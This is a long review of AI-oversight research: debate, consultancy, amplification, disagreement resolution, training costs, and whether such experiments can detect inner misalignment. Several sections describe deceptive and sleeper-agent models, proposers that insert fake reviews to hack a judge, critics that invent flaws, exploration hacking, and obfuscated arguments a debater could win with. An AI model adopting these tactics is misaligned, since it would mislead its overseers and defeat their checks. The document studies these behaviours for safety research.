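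Their probe needed hardly any training data. They gave the model a question about whether it was a helpful AI, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and subtracted the activations for one answer from those for the other. They then measured how far the activations for a new program pointed in the resulting direction. The probe scored 99.3% at ranking bad programs above good ones, where 50% is chance.

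Wen and colleagues built a more flexible version of the probe and tried many settings. It worked well on the sleeper agent, but on their own RLHF-trained model even the best settings did little better than chance. Because reporting the best result favors the probe, this failure is stronger evidence against it.

The experiment does not show why the probe failed. A plausible explanation is that the sleeper agent has two modes of behavior, and a probe can detect when the trigger has switched it from one to the other. The RLHF-trained model has no trigger, and it may produce right and wrong programs in much the same way, with no internal sign that the wrong ones are wrong. It would then be misleading people without lying in the usual sense, and a lie detector would have nothing to detect. A different probe might still succeed, but a detector's success on a model built to deceive is poor evidence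 that it will catch misleading behavior that arises by accident.

### Arguing for and against a model's own beliefs

Whether a debater is lying depends on what it believes. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* tests the role of belief with questions that have no agreed answer. The researchers began with 300 moral dilemmas and contentious questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity.

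The researchers took a stable answer as a sign of belief. Each of four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) answered every question five times, and its most common answer counted as its belief. The models then answered reworded versions, and the researchers dropped every question on which any model changed its position. This left 145 questions.

Before some of the debates, models chose their side after reading a description of a judge who disagreed with them. One judge was a vindictive person who favored vigilante justice. The models often abandoned their own position for the one the judge seemed to prefer, but rarely did so when the prompt did not describe the judge. In versions of debate where the model picks its answer, it may therefore pick the one the judge already prefers.

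The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, did not play any of these characters and had instructions to be objective. In the main set of debates, both models wrote their arguments at the same time, and each pair argued both sides of every question. All four models had higher Elo ratings when they defended their own beliefs than when they argued against them. In consultancy, they were also more persuasive when they argued for what they believed.

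The researchers take this as support for the idea that lying is harder, but it is at least as likely that the judge shared the debaters' beliefs. The judge usually preferred the same side of a question whoever defended it. Across the 24 verdicts on each question, it chose its more common answer 84.5% of the time on average. Suppose that all four debaters and the judge think it is wrong to break the law to keep a promise. Whichever debater defends the law is then arguing for a belief it shares with the judge, and it will probably win even if conviction makes no difference to how well it argues. Swapping sides doesn't remove this problem. Measuring the judge's beliefs would help, and the researchers suggest this for future work.

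The quality of the arguments also supports this explanation. GPT-5-chat compared arguments that each of four models had written for and against its own belief, without knowing which was which. It tended to prefer the arguments against the model's belief, and for all four models it rated them clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also contained more evidence and attacked the opponent more. So half-hearted arguing does not explain why the models lost when they defended positions they rejected. The researchers suggest that lying may lead to more elaborate arguments, as it sometimes does in people, but they are unsure whether the comparison holds.

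The measure of belief is also weak, as the researchers acknowledge. A model might repeat an answer because its developers trained it to, so consistent answers don't show that it believes them. The evidence on speaking order is more convincing. When debaters took turns, the second speaker won far more than half of the 290 debates in five of the six pairings. A critic that speaks last may therefore have an advantage even when its objections are no better than the proposer's arguments.

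### People and models as judges

In the belief study, the judge was a model with its own opinions. Carro and colleagues, who ran that study, later compared people and models that held false beliefs. People became more accurate after debates, while the models had mixed results. Each of the 507 people in the experiments judged a single debate or consultancy.

The researchers gave the models beliefs by writing a true or false view of the general topic into the models' instructions. For example, a model might start from the false view that supersonic airliners never existed, and then judge a debate about US policy toward them in the 1970s. The table shows how often models with each kind of belief chose the correct claim.

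| Judge | Format | Given a true belief | Given a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 92% → 75% | 11% → 21% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | Improved | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Debate | Improved | 3.5% → 20.2% |

Debate strengthened the initial judgments of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 when they acted as judges. A judge given arguments for both sides can accept the one that matches its initial judgment. A consultant sometimes presents only the opposing argument, which corrected some of Claude's wrong judgments but also reversed many correct ones.

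The paper's title is too sweeping in saying that weaker models do not correct their judgments through debate. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3% to 60.1% across both kinds of belief (p < 0.001), and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9% (p = 0.022). The instructions may also have confused the models, which were told to answer from the assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that keeps its false belief may just be following the first instruction.

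The evidence about people is also limited. The published percentages imply that about 92 people judged debates and 80 judged consultancies. Their final accuracy differed by 9 percentage points, with a standard error of nearly 8, so the final scores alone do not show that debate was better. The improvement within the debate group is the stronger result. Confident judgments were also more often correct. In a pool of people who had read debates, 61.3% of all judgments were correct, compared with 75% of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100.

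Combining several people's verdicts also helped. When the researchers grouped people and gave more weight to confident votes, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it (p = 0.028). Discussing the debate with others did not make people more accurate, and it could make models less accurate. In three-judge panels of copies of one model, an outnumbered judge switched to the majority's answer 25.8% of the time when it was right and 17.7% of the time when it was wrong. In panels of different models, outnumbered judges switched more often when they were wrong.

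People overseeing a capable AI also tend to believe that it is probably right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, recruited 192 people to answer difficult questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right on 75% of them. The participants knew it was usually but not always correct. Half of them first read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when GPT-4 was wrong but gave no overall advantage, so it presumably made them less accurate when GPT-4 was right. In a second study, people who researched GPT-4's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

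This makes model judges a questionable substitute for people. Debate training needs far more verdicts than people can easily provide, so the training experiments in the table all used a model as the judge or verifier. If people benefit more from debate than models do, disappointing results with model judges may understate how well debate works with people. But a debater trained on a model's verdicts learns to persuade that model, and the arguments that do so may not inform a person.

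The mismatch probably depends on the task. Both people and models benefited from the hidden-story debates of Khan and colleagues. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps models most when it supplies missing information and less when they have to give up an existing belief. If so, model judges would be reasonable substitutes for people when the judge knows nothing about the question, but poor ones when it starts with a strong opinion. Carro and colleagues did not vary this directly, so the explanation is tentative.

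### Replacing the contest with cooperation

Some researchers think that the contest itself is the problem, since it rewards debaters for persuading the judge and not for being right. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, borrow from human mediation, in which a third party helps two people find the source of their disagreement. Their protocol works as follows:

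1. Two different models answer the same question independently. The researchers keep only questions on which the models disagree and one of them is right.
2. Each model reads the other's reasoning, lists every point of conflict and decides who has the better argument on each.
3. Each model then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and explains its reasoning again.
4. The exchange ends when they agree, or after five turns.
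5. A weaker judge reads the result and picks an answer.

In the debates used for comparison, each model had to defend its first answer for five rounds. The researchers paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking, and tested both pairs on 620 expert-level questions. The judges were GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B.

| Source of the answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
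| Judge after a debate | 49.2% |
| Judge after reading each model's case, with no exchange between them | 57.0% |
| Judge after Disagreement Resolution | 62.1% |
| First answer of the more accurate model in each pair, with no judge | 64.6% |

Disagreement Resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of question set, judge and pair of models. It won in 11 of the 12 when the researchers balanced the questions so that each model started out right about half the time. A difference in strength between the models therefore doesn't explain the result.

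The other rows make the result less impressive. When judges read two separate cases from models that never interacted, they also did better than with debate. Much of the 12.9-point difference may therefore come from debate's poor performance in this experiment. Disagreement Resolution scored slightly lower than accepting the better model's first answer, although a real overseer would not always know which model was better.

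The judge had very little influence on the outcome, because the models reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions in each set and GPT-4o mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The 62.1% therefore mostly measures how often the two models agreed on the right answer. This comes close to OpenTrust, the protocol in which the judge believes everything. In every exchange, one of the models started with the right answer, yet more than a third of the exchanges ended with the wrong one. In nearly all of those cases, the other model had persuaded it to change its answer.

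The advantage also depended on the judge. For GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, Disagreement Resolution beat debate by an average of 6.3 points with the weakest judge on each question set, but trailed by about 3 points with the two stronger ones. This may be because judges who can follow an argument learn something from a conflict that a consensus would hide.

The main defence of debate is that a cooperative protocol assumes models willing to cooperate, while debate is meant for models that might lie. A dishonest model could argue its partner into a false answer, or two models with the same hidden aim could agree on one immediately, and this judge would almost certainly accept it. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and say that dishonest models would leave both protocols "similarly vulnerable". When they told one model to flatter its partner and seek quick agreement, accuracy hardly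 changed. That is mildly reassuring, but seeking agreement is different from trying to deceive.

Debate is supposed to protect against liars by rewarding debaters for exposing their opponents' falsehoods. It is hard to see what reward would do the same for cooperating models. If developers rewarded both models whenever the judge accepted their shared answer, almost any agreement would earn the reward, whether or not the answer was true. Rewarding only correct answers would require knowing them in advance. Jiang and colleagues tested both protocols without training the models and left training with their own protocol to future work. The 49.2% is therefore evidence against prompted debate with weak judges, but it is much less informative about debate as a training method.

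## What the training costs

Even a training method that makes models more truthful will go unused if it costs too much. Researchers have measured parts of the price of debate, amplification and prover-verifier training, usually one part at a time and in different units. Five costs are worth separating:

- Extra model calls are the additional texts that models have to generate, such as critiques, verdicts and answers to subquestions.
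- Slower learning means that a model needs more training steps to reach the same quality.
- Lost accuracy is what the finished model gives up compared with one trained in the ordinary way.
- Human labels include correct answers, verdicts and demonstrations.
- Engineering effort is the work of getting the method to run and keeping the game balanced.

| Cost | Source | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Extra model calls | Christiano and colleagues | About twice the computation per question |
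| Extra model calls | Reppert and colleagues | Hundreds of calls per answer for some ways of splitting a task |
| Slower learning | Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | A quarter of the learning rate, with about half of each batch spent on the critic |
| Lost accuracy | Kirchner and colleagues | A legibility tax of about 20 points |
| Lost accuracy | Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | About 2.5 points compared with training on true answers, but none compared with the same judge and no critic |
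| Human labels | Christiano and colleagues | Thousands of example decompositions, which an algorithm supplied |
| Human labels | Arnesen and colleagues | 1,611 transcripts with human verdicts to train the judge, which then scored all 15,024 pairs of speeches |
| Engineering effort | Reppert and colleagues; Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Described, but not measured in hours or money |

Nobody has measured all five costs for a single method, so there is no total to compare with ordinary training. Lost accuracy affects users with every answer, while the other four costs fall mostly on the developer during training, because users of a debate-trained model need neither the critic nor the judge. The exception is amplification without distillation, which needs extra model calls for every answer.

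### Where the factor of two came from

The 2018 estimate of the computation needed for amplification depended on how many times each training example was reused. To produce one example, the system called both the model X and H′, the model that imitates the expert, between 3 and 10 times. Christiano and colleagues then trained X on each example about ten times before discarding the example. Producing an example therefore took about as much computation as training on it, which roughly doubled the total computation.

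If X used each example only once, with everything else unchanged, producing an example would take about ten times as much compute as training on it, so the total would be about 11 times that of ordinary training.

The tasks also made training about ten times faster, because X could process a network or list of facts once and then answer many questions about it. The researchers expected realistic tasks to require many more examples of how to split them. They still thought learning from these examples would take less work than learning from complete solutions, because splitting a task with X's help is easier than solving it alone.

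Each training example needs only one round of splitting, because X answers the subquestions directly. The computation per example therefore does not multiply with each further level of subquestions, as it does when a system splits the whole task again for every user. This advantage should carry over to harder tasks, but the factor of two has been shown only on toy problems.

### Early verdicts on competitiveness

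Hubinger was cautiously optimistic about the training competitiveness of debate in 2020, because self-play had already produced strong players of Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft. His main concern was that people can judge far fewer debates than a computer can score games, so a model would have to learn a lot from each verdict. He suggested training a second model to predict human verdicts, but warned that this could create new problems with safety and cost.

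Researchers have largely followed that suggestion, and the judge hacking in the 2026 experiments supports the warning about safety. In retrospect, the comparison with Go looks too favourable. The rules of Go determine the winner without error and with almost no computation, whereas a debate needs a judge model that takes computation to run and makes mistakes.

In their post, Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind regard model judges as a practical necessity because a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, far too many for people to judge quickly. They would have people design the rules of the debate and audit the results. This would reduce the cost of human labels, though nobody has measured how much auditing is enough.

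For amplification, Hubinger thought imitating human language would probably be competitive for tasks that consist mainly of thinking, such as general decision-making, but not for fine motor control. He also considered training the model to earn the overseer's approval, which might be more efficient because judging an answer is usually easier than producing one.

His versions of both methods include tools for inspecting a model's internal workings. In amplification, the overseer would use them to check for deception, and training could become uncompetitive if no model passed the check. The experiments in the table had no such checks, so the complete proposals would probably cost more than the table shows.

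### The competitiveness dilemma

A forum post from 2019, *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment*, questions whether methods like these can be competitive at all. "Prosaic" here refers to building safe AI with roughly today's techniques. The author conjectures that the most capable AI will come from combining the best algorithms with the best training objectives and data, and that any system missing one of these will suffer "a major competitiveness penalty". This leaves a developer with two options:

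- Train a model from scratch to win debates. It misses out on the best objectives and data, so it will be a poor debater and much less useful than its rivals.
- Train the most capable model possible, then retrain it to debate. It starts out competitive, but it may already have acquired goals of its own, and the retraining has to change them.

One commenter replied that amplification and debate depend on the assumption that training on language is enough to produce a competitive system. The commenter thought this assumption was probably right but that its supporters rarely stated it. Another commenter doubted that the assumption was necessary and proposed training a model on its main task and on answering questions at the same time. That commenter said experiments would have to show whether this took only slightly longer. The author later wrote that the original doubts had been reasonable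 but too strong, because pretrained language models had mostly not turned out to be agents with dangerous goals.

Developers have taken the second option. All the language-model debaters described here began as pretrained models, so none of them incurred the penalty for starting from scratch. The experiments are also a poor measure of the penalty for retraining. DeepMind tested its debate-trained model on mathematics, so its results do not show whether the model became better or worse at its other tasks.

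The post also distinguishes two ways a safe method can be less competitive than an unsafe one. It may need more resources (a lack of resource-competitiveness) or become available later (a lack of date-competitiveness). The author was more worried about delay.

Extra model calls need not cause much delay, because a developer can run many of them in parallel. Christiano and colleagues generated their examples on a separate machine, so doubling the computation did not lengthen training. It is harder to offset a lower learning rate by adding machines, because training steps happen one after another. Engineering problems can also cause delays, especially if developers have to find new rules for every kind of task.

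### A game tree in place of training

If debate training is expensive, developers will want to know which versions are worth trying. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment propose a test that needs no training. It selects among many proposals, critiques and rebuttals from existing models, then measures whether the selected proposals are correct.

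The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the debaters and Qwen3.6-35B, a smaller open model, as the judge. The 28 questions came from LiveCodeBench (programming problems), miniF2F-Lean (theorems to prove in a language a computer can check) and ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles). The team chose questions that Sonnet answered correctly between 5% and 60% of the time, to leave room for improvement.

In the version without rebuttals, the procedure is as follows:

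1. The proposer writes N solutions to a question.
2. The critic writes M critiques of each solution.
3. The judge reads each solution with each critique and answers "yes" or "no" to whether the solution is correct. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".
4. For each solution, the researchers calculate the average score it would get against a critic that draws m critiques at random and uses the most damaging one.
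5. They use these averages to apply best-of-n selection to the solutions, and calculate how often the selected solution is correct.

The capital letters are the numbers of texts generated, and the small letters set how strongly each player selects among them. With m = 1, the critic does not select, and a solution's score is the plain average over its critiques.

Suppose a solution has rank r among the N solutions, where N is the highest rank. Best-of-n selection, drawing with replacement, picks it with probability

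(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions, the top-ranked one has a 2% chance of being selected when n is 1, 18% when n is 10 and 33% when n is 20. The researchers can therefore calculate the effect of stronger or weaker selection without generating new solutions.

The table uses invented scores for one right and one wrong solution.

| Solution | No critic | Critique A | Critique B | Average | Most damaging |
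|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Wrong | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

Without a critic, the judge prefers the wrong solution. The average critique is enough to make it prefer the right one. Choosing the most damaging critique increases the right solution's lead but does not improve the proposer's accuracy, because a stronger critic helps only if it changes which solutions the judge ranks highest.

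### What one question costs

For each question, the team generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. That makes 2,500 critiques and 50,000 rebuttals, so Arcadia Alignment puts the total at 52,500 calls to the debater model, costing about $500. Judging all of them cost about $3, because the judge was a small model that produced a single word each time.

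About 95% of the calls were for rebuttals. One more turn, with 20 replies to each rebuttal, would add a million calls per question, which would cost roughly $10,000 at the same price per call. The method is therefore impractical for long debates, which the theory of debate relies on most.

The method is also expensive in absolute terms. At $500 each, the trees for 28 questions cost about $14,000. By contrast, the researchers who trained Qwen3-30B to debate MATH problems estimated that a run of 100 training steps cost about $250. The method saves money mainly when the alternative is reinforcement learning on a much more capable model. It also lets researchers vary the proposer's and critic's selection separately, and they do not have to tune a training run.

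The $500 is not an estimate of what debate training costs per question, because a training run does not need a full tree.

The researchers argue that their selection is strong enough to be informative. It raised the proposer's win rate by more than 20 percentage points and produced judge hacking in some settings. They consider success in this test necessary but not sufficient for a protocol to work in reinforcement learning. It may not be necessary, because training can teach a critic skills that never appear among 50 samples from an untrained one.

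### Is it just more thinking?

On LiveCodeBench, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the win rate but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed that drop, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. On the ARC puzzles, selection helped even without a critic, and rebuttals again raised accuracy. On the Lean proofs, a critic helped but a rebuttal made results worse.

A debate uses more text than a single solution, so the proposer might have done as well without a debate if it had more time to think. To test this, Arcadia Alignment gave Sonnet a thinking budget equal to the longest critique and rebuttal and had it write new solutions on its own. Accuracy rose on all three sets. Debate still did better on LiveCodeBench and ARC, but extra thinking did better on Lean.

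This control is useful, and most earlier studies lacked one, but it matches only the length of a single debate. Scoring one solution in the debate condition used up to 50 critiques and, in the longer version, 1,000 rebuttals, so the total computation was far from equal.

The team also gave the judge more compute on LiveCodeBench, letting it reason before answering and sampling its verdict eight times. This improved accuracy when there was no critic but made little difference otherwise. Debate was still more accurate, so the stronger model's arguments seem to have helped more on this benchmark than extra reasoning by the weaker judge.

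### Whether the critic needs training

In Arcadia's experiments, a prompted critic gave nearly all the benefit. Selecting the most damaging of ten critiques did not measurably change the proposer's accuracy on any of the three sets. If this held in training, developers could leave the critic as it is and use the whole batch to train the proposer.

The result is too uncertain to show that stronger critics are useless. Heavy selection relies on a few extreme critiques, which makes the estimates noisy, and the team says its method cannot detect small gains. Stronger critics helped on five of the ten LiveCodeBench questions, mainly by finding an input on which the program failed. On another question they did harm, because even the best critic could not find such an input.

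Finding such an input can also be less rigorous than it looks. In one problem, a walker moves at random between the points of a star-shaped network, and the program must calculate the expected number of steps until it has visited them all. The proposer had guessed a formula from a single example. For a star with two arms of one point each, the formula gives 6. The calculation in a weak critique also gave 6 and left the judge's score for the program at 0.59. The calculation in a strong critique gave 4, and the score fell to 0.

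The post presents this as a successful counterexample, but the judge rejected an incorrect program because of a miscalculation. The correct value is 5, because the walker reaches one point in one step and then needs four more on average to reach the other.

Using an untrained critic worked better than using none in Arcadia's experiments, but not in DeepMind's preliminary tests.

The most likely explanation is the amount of pressure on the proposer. Over many training steps, a proposer can learn what a fixed critic tends to miss and use the same trick on every problem. Arcadia's method treats each question separately, so it cannot detect a trick that spreads across questions. In some of its results, accuracy was starting to turn down at the strongest selection even with a critic, which may be an early sign of the same problem.

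Averaging may also explain part of the difference. According to a follow-up comment on Arcadia's post, averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques had a large effect, while choosing the most damaging critiques had little effect except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals. The "unoptimized" critic in the main results was an average over 50 critiques. A proposer trained against one critique at a time gets a much noisier reward.

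The critics may also have differed in ability. DeepMind gives few details about its fixed critics, and they may not have had the advantage over the judge that Elasky and colleagues found necessary. Arcadia's team turned off Sonnet's private reasoning to save money, which handicapped its critics. They often raised several supposed flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one. By then the judge had reason to distrust them. Critics that could reason privately first might have gained more from selection.

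A longer training run with a fixed critic would help decide between these explanations. If the proposer gradually learns to exploit the critic, accuracy should rise above the no-critic baseline at first and then fall. If the critic is too weak or its critiques too noisy, accuracy should never rise above the baseline. In the first case, developers might save money by retraining the critic only occasionally.

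### The missing comparison

No study has compared debate with ordinary training at equal total compute on tasks without answer keys. A DeepMind study came closest, but it compared the methods by training step and peak accuracy, on mathematics problems with known answers. As Kenton and colleagues say, a developer who had the answers would train on them directly.

A comparison at equal compute would have to count everything the proposer, critic and judge generate, as well as the training itself. Running the baseline for longer would not be a fair way to use its spare compute, since its accuracy fell after peaking. The baseline should be able to use that compute for a larger judge, more reasoning by the same judge or more solutions per problem.

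Such a comparison could easily change the conclusion. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues in which debate between models was no better for reasoning than a majority vote over the same number of responses. That study involved neither training nor a weaker judge, but it shows that debate's advantage can disappear when the alternative is allowed as many responses.

Success is harder to measure without answer keys. Kenton and colleagues suggest training with small models and scoring the results with a much stronger judge that takes no part in the training. This seems workable, though the stronger judge may share some of the weaker one's biases, in which case judge hacking would look like progress. Experts could check a sample of the answers, but this would require human labels, which the mathematics experiments avoided.

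How much it is worth spending on debate depends on how well ordinary training works on these tasks. If the model's answers get worse as it learns to exploit the judge, more compute will not fix them, and debate could be worth several times the cost of ordinary training. If a larger judge prevents the decline for the same money, the critic is unnecessary.

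## Whether these experiments can test inner alignment

A model trained by debate could answer test questions well and still have the wrong goal. It would have learned to do whatever earned reward in training, and it might behave differently once nobody was checking. Most of the experiments could not have detected this, however carefully the researchers ran them.

### The argument from average behaviour

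The sceptical argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A model with the wrong goal may behave well whenever good behaviour earns a reward.
2. The experiments measure average behaviour in situations where good behaviour earns a reward.
3. A good score therefore cannot distinguish a model with the wrong goal from an honest one.

The first premise could be true in two ways. The model may have learned a stand-in for the intended goal, such as writing solutions in the style of a textbook, which will usually get textbook problems right. Or the model may be deceptive, meaning it has a different goal, knows it is in training, and behaves as intended so that training does not change it. Researchers disagree about how likely deception is, but the premise requires only that it be possible.

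The second premise holds for nearly all of the experiments. Judge accuracy, answer accuracy and win rate are averages over many questions. Kenton and colleagues tested their 2026 model on problems it had not trained on, but they had split one set of problems at random into training and validation halves, and the same judge scored both. Their test shows whether the model can solve new problems of the same kind, not what it does when there is no judge.

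Averages also hide rare events. Suppose a model deliberately gives a false answer to one question in 10,000. A test of 1,000 questions has about a 90% chance of containing no such answer. If the model also makes honest mistakes on a quarter of the questions, a single deliberate falsehood would be hard to pick out from about 250 other errors.

However, a bad score can still expose a wrong goal. The proposer that inserted fake reviews into its solutions had clearly learned to persuade the judge, and its accuracy fell as a result. The experiments miss only wrong goals that don't change behaviour during the test, or change it too rarely to notice. How much this matters depends on the damage a rare failure can do. One false answer in 10,000 math problems would do little harm, but a single falsified safety test on a new AI system could be disastrous.

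### Hubinger's safeguards

In 2020 Hubinger left open whether amplification or debate would produce inner-aligned models, and he assessed both only in combination with safeguards. He doubted that inspecting a finished model would be enough, since a deceptive model could try to trick the inspectors. His safeguards therefore operate during training, using transparency tools that let an overseer examine a model's internal workings.

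| Method | Safeguard | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Intermittent oversight: a person helped by an earlier version of the model regularly inspects the new version for deception | The model may become deceptive between inspections and then hide it |
| Amplification | Relaxed adversarial training: the model also trains to lower the overseer's estimate of the risk of catastrophe | The model may learn to pass the inspection without becoming safe |
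| Debate | Each debater can examine the other's internal workings and win by showing the judge evidence of deception | Debaters need examples of deception to learn from |

For amplification, Hubinger suggested checking whether the model is myopic, a simpler property than deception. A myopic model chooses each output by a fixed standard, such as how close it is to what a team of human experts would say, and ignores the output's later consequences. It would have no reason to deceive an overseer now for a later advantage. Hubinger saw a particular risk in versions of amplification that train the model to win the overseer's approval, because they directly reward fooling the overseer.

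Debate has a further complication because one side has to argue for something it does not believe. A check that penalized every sign of deception would also penalize a critic for doing its job of attacking a correct solution. Debaters would also seem to need deceptive models to practise on in order to learn what deception looks like from the inside, but developers are trying not to create such models.

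DeepMind's critic had no transparency tools and could not read the proposer's private reasoning. It is also uncertain how well such tools would work, because a probe that detected a model built to deceive failed on one that had accidentally learned to mislead people.

### Planting a known bad aim

One reply to the sceptical argument is that researchers can deliberately give a model a bad aim and see whether training removes it. OpenAI rewarded its sneaky prover for following instructions to deceive, so that experiment doesn't test whether training can remove a bad aim. A test would need rewards that conflict with the aim.

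Kenton and colleagues ran such a test using prompts. They told the proposer to solve the problem correctly in its private reasoning, then deceive the judge with a convincing solution that hid one subtle error, such as a wrong sign, and reached a wrong final answer. In some runs, they also told the critic to bring about the wrong verdict by defending wrong solutions and inventing flaws in right ones. The judge had its usual instructions, and the rewards still depended on its verdicts.

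| Judge | Players told to mislead | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Proposer, with no critic | Accuracy recovered to about its usual peak |
| Normal | Proposer, facing an ordinary critic | Accuracy recovered, and the judge stayed more reliable than without a critic |
| Weakened | Proposer, with no critic | Accuracy rose, then the proposer began to hack the judge |
| Weakened | Proposer, facing an ordinary critic | Similar to the result with the normal judge |
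| Weakened | Proposer and critic | Peak accuracy was about the same as in ordinary debate, but verdicts were less reliable |

Accuracy started much lower than usual in these runs and then recovered, but the paper plots the recovery without giving figures for the peaks. Early in training, the proposer made unexplained leaps in its reasoning and sometimes revealed its instructions, in one case by writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Later, its solutions looked just like those of a proposer with ordinary instructions. Kenton and colleagues think it was easier to win by solving the problem than by hiding an error.

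With the weakened judge and no critic, the misled proposer took longer to start hacking than an ordinary proposer did. It spent about the first 20% of training learning to ignore its instructions. By then its rewards were already high, so it had less to gain from fooling the judge.

Training did not correct the misled critic's behavior. Early on, the critic was vague, missed obvious errors and sometimes conceded to flawed mathematics. Later it made up arithmetic errors and bluffed frequently, and the weakened judge accepted its claims. The proposer's accuracy still improved, much as it did against an ordinary critic.

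In both roles, the models ended up doing what training rewarded, so the results don't show that the critic kept its bad aim while the proposer gave one up. The critic earned a reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one. When the solution was correct, the critic's instructions and rewards therefore favored the same behavior, and training did not discourage it from inventing flaws. Critics with ordinary instructions also bluffed against this judge.

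### Instructions and learned goals

Kenton and colleagues call their test "a relatively mild stress test", which seems right because an instruction in a prompt is easier to remove than a learned goal.

The instruction is text in the prompt for every problem, and training only has to teach the model to ignore it. The underlying model could already solve many of the problems and had no aim of its own to get them wrong. A learned goal is part of the model's weights, so it would remain if the prompt changed.

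The instruction also conflicted with the proposer's rewards throughout training. It called for a wrong answer to every problem, so the proposer had constant opportunities to learn that right answers earned more reward. A learned goal could affect only some tasks. For example, a model with the goal of sabotaging only certain kinds of research could solve every math problem honestly, and training on math would never penalize that goal.

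In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained language models to behave deceptively and found that the behaviour persisted through safety training. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues observed that a model which learns to exploit flaws in its rewards can become misaligned more broadly, which suggests that such behaviour may appear without developers planting it. If so, judge hacking could produce bad goals as well as wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues cite both studies and leave tests of learned misbehaviour to future work.

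### What a safety case would have to assume

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) works out what a developer would have to show to base a safety case on debate training. Its example is an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for instance by producing false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre.

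The argument rests on four claims:

1. Training has taught the model to play the debate game about as well as it can.
2. A model that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small, known share of cases.
3. The share of wrong answers stays small during use, because training continues.
4. Errors at that rate cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome.

Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so they need not establish the model's goals. They address the argument from average behaviour by continuing the rewards indefinitely. Every action the agent takes goes to a debate, and the company regularly retrains the model on the results. A deceptive model would have no unsupervised period to wait for.

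This works only if the stakes are low, meaning that no small number of decisions can do much damage. Suppose one bad action can waste at most an hour of computing and the developer retrains the model after every 50 actions. A sudden change in behaviour would then waste at most 50 hours before retraining could correct it. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that the model will use its remaining errors to do as much harm as possible. If a few errors could be catastrophic, retraining would come too late, and the developer would need separate evidence that the model was not just behaving well to get through training.

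The first claim depends on the model exploring as intended, because reinforcement learning can reinforce only what a model tries. In exploration hacking, a model avoids strategies that would earn high rewards to keep training from reinforcing them. For example, a debater might hide a strong counterargument from people by never using it. Its rewards would level off, and training would appear to have finished.

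The players in DeepMind's main experiment levelled off too. Nothing suggests that they were holding back on purpose, but the curve would look just as flat if they were. Kenton and colleagues, who ran the experiment, say they cannot fully explain the plateau.

Buhl and colleagues therefore require an "exploration guarantee", evidence that the model is not passing up substantial rewards. They suggest several ways to look for it, such as taking many samples from a trusted model and keeping the best, to estimate what further exploration would find. A developer could also hold one debater fixed and keep training its opponent. If the fixed debater's rewards hardly fell, this would be some evidence that it had not been holding back. The researchers do not know how to get a robust guarantee and expect it to require new methods for looking inside models.

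They prefer this problem to detecting scheming because a shortfall in reward is a definite quantity, while scheming is hard to define. That advantage disappears if the judge is unreliable. Without a critic, DeepMind's proposer explored well enough to discover that fake reviews earned reward. An exploration guarantee for that model would have shown that it had fully learned to fool the judge. Buhl and colleagues recognize that the guarantee is much more useful when the reward is trustworthy, and they expect getting good human judgments to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

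They do not think anyone could make a strong safety case of this kind yet. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes work on alignment safety cases for justifying systems after development, whereas safety-critical industries use safety cases to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. This proposal seems less open to that criticism than most because it would shape the training itself.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

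The second claim fails if a debater can win with a false argument whose flaw neither side can locate. Training would then reward dishonesty, and a model that learned to play the debate game perfectly would be a skilled liar. Barnes and Christiano found such obfuscated arguments in debates between people, and illustrated them with an example about a number that nobody had factored.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how the same trick works over several rounds. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that none contains a factor. The opponent must choose one interval to challenge. If that interval contains no factor, the debate continues on a true claim and the dishonest debater wins.

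Their protocol relieves the opponent of having to find the flaw. One player, the prover, makes the argument, and the other, the estimator, only assigns probabilities:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
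4. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the players repeat steps 2 and 3 with it.
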